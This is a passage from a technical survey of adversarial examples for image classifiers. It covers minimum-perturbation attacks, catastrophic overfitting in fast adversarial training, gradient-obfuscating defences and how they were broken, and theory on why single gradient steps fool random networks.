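| ℓ2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| ℓ1 | not tested | 49.5% | 33.3% | 29.5% |

Croce and Hein added FAB's components to DeepFool separately on an MNIST network, and each made the attack stronger. FAB's large lead over PGD in ℓ2 and ℓ1 comes partly from one MNIST network on which PGD worked badly, but FAB still had most of the best averages when that network was excluded. On a simplified version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. For all five budgets on CIFAR-10, FAB with 100 starts took 12,093 seconds and PGD took 31,900, though PGD could have saved time by skipping images on which it had already succeeded at a smaller budget.

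Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change FAB's steps. On one CIFAR-10 defence, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% accuracy. After Croce and Hein divided the scores by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step. FAB left 0.3% on the original network.

MarginAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, uses separate moves to change the label and to stay close to the clean image. A restoration move goes towards the boundary, as in DeepFool. A projection move then reduces the distance to the clean image while changing the margin as little as possible, which in ℓ2 means moving roughly parallel to the boundary. The projection moves shrink as the attack continues, and the last moves are all restorations so that the attack ends with a changed label.

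Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack converges to a locally nearest boundary point if it enters a suitable neighbourhood of that point. The proof allows for the sudden gradient changes of ReLU networks but does not show that the attack will reach such a neighbourhood. The next table compares success rates within a fixed ℓ2 distance and time per batch. Carlini and Wagner's attack has to repeat its search with different weights on the margin, and the table shows the version that tries five weights.

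| Dataset and ℓ2 distance | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | MarginAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.73 | 69.9%, 1.1 s | 85.9%, 9.0 s | 88.4%, 3.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 52.6%, 21 s | 71.7%, 169 s | 73.9%, 51 s |
| ImageNet, 50 | 66.3%, 44 s | 71.0%, 872 s | 74.9%, 249 s |

The distances for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For the success rates, Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for 2,000 iterations and MarginAttack for 200, with ten random starts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The times are for 200 iterations of each attack from a single start, so they don't give the full time needed to reach these success rates.

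### Correcting the final direction

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbations and the normal to the decision boundary, which should be 1 for the smallest perturbation. It was 0.89 on LeNet, but only 0.14 on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger residual network. DeepFool's perturbations were also larger than necessary, and could typically shrink by about 10% before many of them stopped working.

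Their revised attack runs DeepFool until the label changes at some point z. It then keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to the gradient there:

x_new = x + [(z − x)ᵀg / ‖g‖₂²] g, where g = ∇m(z).

If the boundary were flat, x_new would be close to its nearest point. On a curved boundary it may be some distance away, so DeepFool starts again from x_new. In the two-coordinate example, this correction moves the attack from (1.22, 0.03) to (0.36, 0.57), where the label is correct again. One more DeepFool step reaches a misclassified point 0.94 from the origin, and another round reaches one 0.91 away. The attack computes six gradients in total.

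The pseudocode stops only if the label is still wrong after the correction. In this example it never stops, because the boundary curves away from the clean input and every corrected point falls short of the boundary. An implementation therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds and should return the closest misclassified point.

The revision raised the cosine to 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and 0.80 on the larger network. A cosine of 0.72 is still an angle of about 44 degrees. The next table gives the median ℓ2 distance, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets. The ALMA attack combines the perturbation's size and the margin in one function and adjusts the weight between them.

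| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool finds perturbations of nearly the same size as FAB and ALMA do, so most of its advantage over them is that it uses fewer gradients. DeepFool's perturbations are about 1.7 to 3.4 times as large as SuperDeepFool's, so its errors on real networks can be much worse than the 36% in the two-coordinate example. On a particularly robust MNIST network, ALMA found smaller perturbations than SuperDeepFool (1.26 against 1.37) but used 1,000 gradients instead of 52.

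Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used the revised attack in AutoAttack to replace the Auto-PGD run that targets different wrong classes. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this reduced the number of gradients computed by 23% to 65%. On five of the networks, robust accuracy was either unchanged or up to 4.2 points lower than with the original set of attacks. On the sixth it was 0.8 points higher, so the new set was weaker there. They shrank any perturbation that exceeded the budget, but the smaller perturbation seldom changes the label if the attack has already found the nearest boundary point.

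### Minimum-perturbation attacks in 2025 and 2026

For scientific measurements, the size of a change in standard errors may matter more than its Euclidean size. *MiniFool* (2025) searches for small label-changing perturbations and weights them by the measurement uncertainties, so a change to a precisely measured value counts for more than the same change to an uncertain one. If a small perturbation can't easily reach the target score, the best solution may leave the label unchanged, which DeepFool's stopping rule would not allow. The user can multiply all the uncertainties by a common factor and see how the classification responds. The search takes more computation than many other attacks.

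Scionis and colleagues combine several minimum-perturbation attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image. They measure computation in queries, counting each forward pass and each backward pass as one. Their selection method starts with no attacks and repeatedly assigns queries to whichever attack improves the combined result most per query. A weaker attack may therefore get only 100 or 200 queries while a stronger one gets 1,000.

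They tested the combinations on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences that they had not used to select the attacks. In ℓ2, a combination with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the 13. In ℓ1, combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. In ℓ∞, they did so on up to 10.

Scionis and colleagues also show how much a ranking depends on the chosen budget. Suppose every image on network A has a distance of 0.6, while on network B half the images have a distance of 0.3 and half a distance of 1. At ε = 0.5, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 50%, but at ε = 0.8, A falls to 0% while B stays at 50%. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

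Their alternative ranking uses the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. It still relies on the distances their attacks found, so if every attack misses a nearby boundary point, the network looks more robust than it is at some values of ε.

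## Networks whose gradients mislead a single step

Training a network on FGSM images is far cheaper than training it on PGD images. The developer then minimises the average of

L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y)), y)

over the training images, as a cheap stand-in for the highest loss within the budget. The weights θ appear twice here, in the loss and in the gradient that chooses the perturbation, so training can lower the average in two ways. It can lower the loss everywhere within the budget, which makes the network robust. Or it can turn the gradient at x so that the FGSM step leads somewhere harmless, while high losses remain elsewhere within the budget. Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking.

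A single pixel is enough for an example. Let the pixel change by s, with a budget of 1, and let the margin be

m(s) = 0.5 − s + w(s),

where w(s) is 2s limited to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. Brightening the pixel lowers the margin almost everywhere, and the label changes once s exceeds 0.6. Between −0.05 and 0.05, however, w reverses the slope. FGSM computes its gradient at s = 0, darkens the pixel and ends at s = −1, where the margin has risen to 1.4. Two half-steps go to −0.5 and back to 0. Smaller steps from the clean image fail as well, because they either keep returning to 0 or get stuck near −0.05. An attacker who ignores the gradient and picks a random point within the budget succeeds 20% of the time.

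### A random step before the gradient step

Tramèr and colleagues, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found gradient masking in ImageNet networks trained with single-step attacks. One was an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on images moved one step towards the least likely class. That step produced 19% of the loss of an iterative attack against an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% against the adversarially trained one. The cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's loss curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. The loss had not gone flat, since the average gradient was longer in this network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10).

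Their attack, R+FGSM, leaves this region with a small random step before it computes the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y)),

where z is a vector of normally distributed random numbers. The attack still needs only one gradient, and the two steps together stay within ε. With α = ε/2, the value in their experiments, the steps cancel wherever their signs disagree, so each pixel ends either unchanged or ε away from its clean value. If half the signs disagree, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is only 71% of FGSM's. In the one-pixel example the attack works whenever the random half-step goes right, which is half the time.

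The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/256. All three attacks aim at the least likely class.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
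| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

A single gradient step adds less than five points to the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3, making the network look almost completely robust. Taking a random step before the gradient step raises the error to 64.8%, more than two gradient steps do. If the two gradient steps each used half the budget, the attacks differ only in their first half-step, and a random direction worked better there than the gradient. But on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, two gradient steps did slightly better.

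Transferred images also revealed the masking. Images computed against Inception v4 raised the adversarially trained network's error to 36.3%, ten points more than images computed with its own gradient did. Images computed against the adversarially trained network fooled Inception v4 less often than images from an ordinary Inception v3 did (31.1% against 39.2%). Training had therefore weakened the attack itself as well as teaching the network to resist it.

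Ensemble training takes some of its perturbations from fixed networks, whose gradients it cannot change. In the two Inception v3 networks trained this way, the single step reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss, and two gradient steps again beat the random step. The networks' gradients had become more informative, but white-box iterative attacks still fooled the networks about as often as before.

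### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can set in suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, describe training runs in which a reasonably robust network loses all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs, while it continues to resist FGSM. They named this catastrophic overfitting. They also reported that a random start could prevent it:

δ = Clip(η + α · sign(∇L(x + η, y))), with η uniform between −ε and ε in every pixel.

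R+FGSM starts at a corner of a half-sized region, whereas this version may start anywhere within the budget. Its gradient step is also longer and needs clipping. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for ε = 8/255 under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 random starts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
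| Clean image, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Random, stopped early | 16/255 | 70.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | not stated | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The two collapsed networks have higher clean accuracy than the PGD-trained one, so a developer who monitored only clean and FGSM accuracy might well choose one of them. Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stop training when accuracy drops. FGSM training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training.

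One proposed explanation for why random starts help is that they make the training images more varied. FGSM perturbs every pixel by exactly ε, and R+FGSM with α = ε/2 perturbs each by either 0 or ε, so neither produces the values in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tested this explanation by moving every pixel of the PGD training perturbations to ±ε. The resulting networks reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD training, so intermediate values were evidently unnecessary when the attack took several steps.

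Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. The root-mean-square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With a random start, ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the typical change to a pixel is about 7/255. With α = 16/255, every pixel ends at one of its limits, so the change is the full 8/255, and training collapsed at this setting. To separate the effect of the change's size from that of randomness, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, almost the same as with the random start (45.6%) and far above FGSM with the full step (36.4%).

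Perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation, though. R+FGSM perturbations are shorter still, but when Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks on them, accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Networks trained with their own version averaged 86.2%, with little variation between runs.

A random start also mostly postpones the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy still fell to zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer training, a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

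*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts help training recover after it has begun to overfit. In its experiment, FGSM training without a random start switched to PGD for a few batches whenever it collapsed. The network remained robust through several collapses and recoveries, while training with random starts alone collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

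### Measuring the change in the gradient

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the loss is to linear within the budget by the gradient alignment, the average of

cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y)) = ∇L(x, y)ᵀ∇L(x + η, y) / (‖∇L(x, y)‖₂ · ‖∇L(x + η, y)‖₂)

over images x and random perturbations η within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there, and is close to 0 if the gradients are nearly at right angles. In the one-pixel example it is −0.9, because 95% of the permitted region slopes the opposite way from the clean image.

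They followed these quantities through FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The collapse came around epoch 23.

| Quantity on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The alignment fell within one epoch. Before that, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so a single step was almost as good as many. Afterward, the FGSM perturbations were practically harmless, and training on them resembled training on clean images.

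The researchers looked for the cause in a much smaller network that had collapsed in the same way. It had one convolutional layer with four filters, small patterns of weights that the network applies to each patch of the image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. On a clean image it left most of its ReLU units off, but slight random noise switched nearly half of them on. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

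Suppose the filter has equal outgoing weights and 5% of its units are on for the clean image. Noise then leaves half of all the units on, including half of that 5%. Only units that are on contribute to the gradient, so the alignment is 0.025/√(0.05 × 0.5), or about 0.16. The noise has moved the image into a region where a different set of units is on, although no pixel has changed much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse in the deep network to particular filters.

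Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y))].

The weight λ balances the penalty against the loss on attacked images. *SORA* (2026), a paper on second-order training attacks, uses λ = 0.2 for every dataset when it compares GradAlign with other methods. The penalty depends on the gradient's direction but not its length, so training cannot reduce it by shrinking all the gradients. With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at any CIFAR-10 budget up to 16/255, or at 24/255 or 32/255, and it remained stable for up to 200 epochs. Training with GradAlign took about three times as long as plain FGSM training because the penalty contains gradients that must themselves be differentiated.

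Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger perturbation budgets, and adding GradAlign prevented this at ε = 16/255. The pattern was less regular on ImageNet. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs at 6/255. The 6/255 result comes from few runs because repeating ImageNet training takes so much computation.

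### Explanations and remedies since 2025

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, describes training images on which the attack step lowers the loss, as the FGSM step does in the one-pixel example. A few of these "abnormal adversarial examples" appear before the collapse, while the network is still robust, so the thesis adds a penalty that discourages them.

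Two other explanations concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation is the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. This finding may describe the effects of the collapse better than its cause, because it comes from comparing networks before and after the collapse.

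Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training does not repair the damage from catastrophic overfitting. He saved the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

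For each checkpoint Pan also kept a moving average of the weights,

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w,

updated after every batch. He then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, but for checkpoints after the collapse, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Training has almost no reason to return along a path on which its loss barely changes.

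The average stayed at 44–46% through the collapse, largely because it responds slowly, with the latest 100 batches contributing only about 5% of its value. But this delay doesn't explain everything. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and did not collapse during training in the other seven.

Pan replaces the weights with their average whenever accuracy under PGD on validation images drops more than eight points below its best value. This reset does not fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan applies it to a stronger single-step method that penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, although the reset took effect in only one of those four. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible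 with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026), by Pan and Xin Yao, compares many of the remedies under common training settings. The table gives its AutoAttack accuracy results at ε = 8/255, with standard deviations where they exceed two points. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from a perturbation based on earlier training steps.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
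|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% (±3.8) |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% (±5.3) | 21.4% (±2.2) | 16.3% |
| Penalty on abnormal examples | 47.4% | 22.7% | 8.7% (±11.7) |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark selects the checkpoint that did best on validation images. The penalty on abnormal examples is unreliable on Tiny-ImageNet, where the standard deviation of its score exceeds the mean, although the thesis describes it as an effective cure. Averaging the weights adds about six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, so the last row is the fairer standard for methods that also average their weights. By that standard, the best single-step methods now match PGD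 training. The time saved is moderate, since Pan's method takes 1.05 hours and PGD takes about two. The resets never took effect on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the scores there are those of the underlying method.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) takes another approach, replacing the sign step with an ℓp step whose norm adapts during training. For finite p, pixels with small slopes move less, so the perturbation is shorter in ℓ2, which should help if Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation is right. In one CIFAR-10 run with a noisy start and a consistency penalty, FGSM collapsed at epoch 37 and the adaptive step did not. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive step without those additions still collapsed late in training at one setting.

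The starting weights may matter as much as the attack. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on Caltech256 photographs with FGSM. Training only the bias terms was stable at every tested ε below 24, while a ResNet-50 trained from scratch collapsed at ε = 8. The two models also differ in architecture and in how many weights were trained, so pretraining may not fully explain the difference in stability.

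### Defences that hide the gradient

Ten PGD steps reveal the problem on most collapsed networks. Some defences also defeat attacks that take many small steps, because each new gradient is as useless as the first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, and distinguishes three causes.

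Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because part of the computation has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero except at the few points where an entry flips, where it doesn't exist.

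Athalye and colleagues run the real encoding forwards but use a smooth substitute when they compute the gradient backwards. Entry k of the substitute is

max(0, x − k/10), limited to at most 1.

(Athalye and colleagues say that rounding the approximation down gives the real encoding, but it has to be rounded up.) The approximation has a slope of 1 for every entry that is currently on, so the pixel's gradient becomes the sum of the network's slopes for the first six entries. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031, where an attack designed by the defence's developers had left 50%. The developers reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

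Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in its treatment of the input. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of units each time the network runs, so a gradient computed on one run is for a different set of active units than the next run will use. Its developers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues used a multi-step attack that averaged ten gradients at every step, each computed with a new random selection, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

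Averaging helps because it makes the signs more reliable. Suppose the noise in a pixel's slope is normally distributed with a standard deviation four times the true slope. One gradient then has the correct sign 60% of the time, and the average of ten has it 79% of the time. An attack that splits ε equally among its steps would move such a pixel an average of 0.2ε in the right direction with one noisy gradient per step, and 0.57ε with ten.

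Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations. If each of 100 successive stages halves the gradient, less than 10⁻³⁰ of it remains, which is too little for an attacker to use. PixelDefend causes this by running an image-generating network over the input, pixel by pixel, to find a more probable image nearby, which it then classifies. Its developers considered an attack through this whole computation impractical and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran this purification in full but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which reduced accuracy to 9%.

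"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% on six of these, one of which was proposed as a way to study and detect adversarial examples rather than as a defence. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The claims for the other two defences, which both used adversarial training, held up. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and a network trained on adversarial images generated from an earlier network kept 15% at half that budget.

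### Checking whether an attack has failed

Low success may mean that the network is robust or that the attack is poor, and comparing attacks with different numbers of steps can help tell which. A white-box attack that takes many steps should succeed at least as often as a single step, and if it doesn't, it has probably become stuck. The comparison should cover many images and give the attack enough steps. On one image, an unlucky step length can make six equal steps worse than five. In Pan's experiments, a collapsed network scored 86% under three PGD steps of 2/255, while ten steps destroyed its accuracy. Starting from the clean image, three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, so they can't use the full budget of 8/255.

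With an unlimited budget, the attack must succeed on every image, because the attacker could turn any image into one of something else. Testing this would reveal the problem with the RBF support vector machine, on which the attacker at −0.2 moves left forever. Success should also rise clearly as the budget grows, long before it becomes unlimited.

Attacks that don't use the target's gradients should not beat a white-box attack, because a white-box attacker could run them too. Yet adversarial images transferred from another network lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while the developers' own white-box attack had lowered it only to 80%. Athalye and colleagues also recommend trying at least 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget on images where the gradient attack failed.

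A defence that passes these checks may still obscure its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but developers began to treat it as sufficient proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to this, particularly for defences that inject random noise, because the five signs on the list do not characterise all obfuscation. An attack designed for the finished defence by someone who knows how it works is a stronger test, but its result depends on the attacker's skill. The developers of thermometer encoding designed an attack specifically for it, yet the accuracy they measured for the adversarially trained network was 50 points too high.

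## Networks for which one step is nearly enough

An attacker gains from a second gradient only if it differs from the first. If the gradient is the same everywhere within the perturbation budget, ten small steps end where one large step would, after ten times the computation. Goodfellow and colleagues expected neural networks to be close to this case. Engineers choose ReLU and maxout units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. They also tune sigmoid networks so that the units, which flatten out at large inputs, stay mostly in the range where they respond almost linearly.

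Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that small perturbations are dangerous because of linear behaviour in many dimensions. One step can be enough even when small perturbations are not dangerous. On a linear classifier with two classes, one step always finds the best perturbation, but that perturbation may have to be large to change the predicted class.

### Linear scores in many dimensions

A sign step moves a linear score by ε‖w‖₁, a sum with one term for each input. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the step changes each input by ε = 0.1. With 100 inputs, ‖w‖₁ is 1 and the score moves by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, ‖w‖₁ is 100 and the score moves by 10, though each input still changes by only 0.1. Random changes of ±0.1 typically move the score by 0.01 with 100 inputs and 0.1 with 10,000, so the sign step goes from 10 times as effective as noise to 100 times.

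Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random noise of ±0.25 per pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images whose perturbations were the same size. Training on FGSM images lowered a similar network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though they tested it only with single-step attacks.

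Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the clean score is a sum over the same inputs, so it grows too. The attacker cares about the ratio of the step's effect to the clean score. The table compares the two for the weights above, when each input contributes 0.002 to the clean score.

| | 100 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
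| Effect of the sign step | 0.1 | 10 |
| Clean score, all contributions favour the correct class | 0.2 | 20 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical clean score, contributions with random signs | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Ratio | 5 | 50 |

If the contributions agree, extra inputs don't help the attacker. Tanay and Griffin tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. A linear SVM misclassified 2.7% of the clean images at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of them, they needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

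They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half, so the attacker can reach the boundary only by turning the right half grey, which a person would notice.

Their own explanation is that a boundary can tilt until it lies close to the images without misclassifying many of them. Suppose the images have variance 1 in the direction that separates the classes and variance 10⁻⁶ in a second direction, and are normally distributed in both. If the weight vector turns from 9 to 81 degrees away from the first direction, towards the second, the classifier changes its label for only 0.2% of the images, but the typical distance from an image to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth. An attacker can then cross the boundary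 by moving an image in a direction in which real images hardly vary.

The objection refutes the claim that high dimension is enough to make a linear classifier vulnerable. It doesn't affect the claim that one step suffices, because a single step is still optimal for every two-class linear classifier in Tanay and Griffin's examples. The last two rows of the table also still hold, because contributions to the clean score largely cancel when their signs are random, and the attacker's advantage then does grow with the number of inputs.

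### Two layers of random weights

Contributions with random signs are what a network has before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_l ψ(w_l · x), summed over k hidden units,

where ψ is the activation function. Each a_l is +1 or −1 at random, and each weight vector w_l has independent, normally distributed entries with variance 1/d. The input has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the sign of f gives the class.

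For a smooth activation function, the argument needs only the sizes of the output, the gradient and the curvature. The output typically stays the same size as d grows, because the random signs cancel. The gradient's length also stays constant, but the curvature constant β falls roughly as 1/√d, because in high dimension each weight vector is almost at right angles to any given direction.

Suppose d = 10,000, the input has length 100, the gradient has length 1, and β = 0.01. A step of length r = 2 along the gradient should change the output by 2, with an error of at most βr²/2 = 0.02. The step is 2% of the input's length. With d = 100 and β = 0.1, the same step is 20% of the input's length, and the error is at most 0.2.

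The theorem applies to an input that is fixed before the weights are drawn at random. For any failure probability p, a single gradient step changes the sign of the output with probability at least 1 − p. The step's length is at most a constant times √log(1/p), a bound that doesn't depend on d. The number of hidden units k must exceed a constant times log³(1/p) and may grow almost exponentially with d.

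ReLU networks have no finite β, so Bubeck and colleagues have to bound the effect of units that switch on or off. With d = 10,000, a step of length 1 at right angles to the input, in a direction chosen without looking at the weights, switches about one unit in 300. The changes from different units have random signs and partly cancel, so the gradient changes by only about 8% of its length.

If the gradient changes by at most a fraction α of its length anywhere within reach of a gradient step, the true change in the score is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the predicted change. The attack follows the gradient, which depends on the weights, so the proof has to bound α for all directions at once. For ReLU networks, the proof requires k to be at least about d log²d and well below exponential in d.

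The effect also appears at modest sizes. In experiments on 100 random networks with 100 inputs each, one gradient step always changed the sign when d and k were above about 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although the deeper ones needed larger d and k.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a wider range of activation functions.

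### Deeper random networks

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove a similar result for any fixed number of layers. Again the input is fixed and the weights are independent and normally distributed. With probability at least 1 − p, moving along the gradient reaches a point where the output has the opposite sign and is at least as large as before. The perturbation's length, divided by the input's, is at most

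c√(log(1/p)/d),

where c grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The proof splits the change in the gradient into one term per hidden layer. Each term combines the units that switch in that layer with the weights before and after it. The narrowest earlier layer matters most because it limits how many dimensions the signals from nearby inputs can occupy when they reach the later one. Bartlett and colleagues use this limit to show that every term is small across a large region around the input.

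The guarantee requires every layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The proof uses an exponent of 240 for each hidden layer, so the guarantee applies only to networks far wider than any real one. For networks of ordinary size, the experiments by Bubeck and colleagues are better evidence.

The vulnerability disappears with enough layers, because each random ReLU layer tends to bring the signals from different inputs closer together. Two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one wide layer and 60 after two. Bartlett and colleagues prove that at a depth of at least d³, with suitable widths, the output is nearly the same for all inputs of equal length, so no small perturbation can change its sign.

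### What training changes

Neither theorem covers a trained network, whose weights depend on the training images and on one another. The proofs also require the score to be small compared with how much a step along the gradient can change it, but training raises the correct class's score on the training images. Adversarial training can shrink the gradient or turn it in a direction that doesn't help the attack. Bubeck and colleagues mention that networks trained with FGSM can resist a one-step attack but still fail against several steps. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks that start from random weights remain nearly linear after training.

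Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, give a partial answer for two-layer networks. They assume that all training inputs lie in a linear subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the input space. Gradient descent then changes the first layer's weights only within that subspace, so they keep their random starting values in the directions perpendicular to it. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, training never changes the weights attached to it, and an attacker who brightens that pixel is exploiting weights that are still random.

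In these perpendicular directions, the gradient changes by a fraction of its length that shrinks toward zero as the number of such directions grows. The proof assumes that only the first layer is trained and that the activation function is smooth, with a slope that never falls below a positive constant. Real photographs don't lie exactly in a linear subspace, but many hardly vary in some directions. Those are also the directions that matter in Tanay and Griffin's account.

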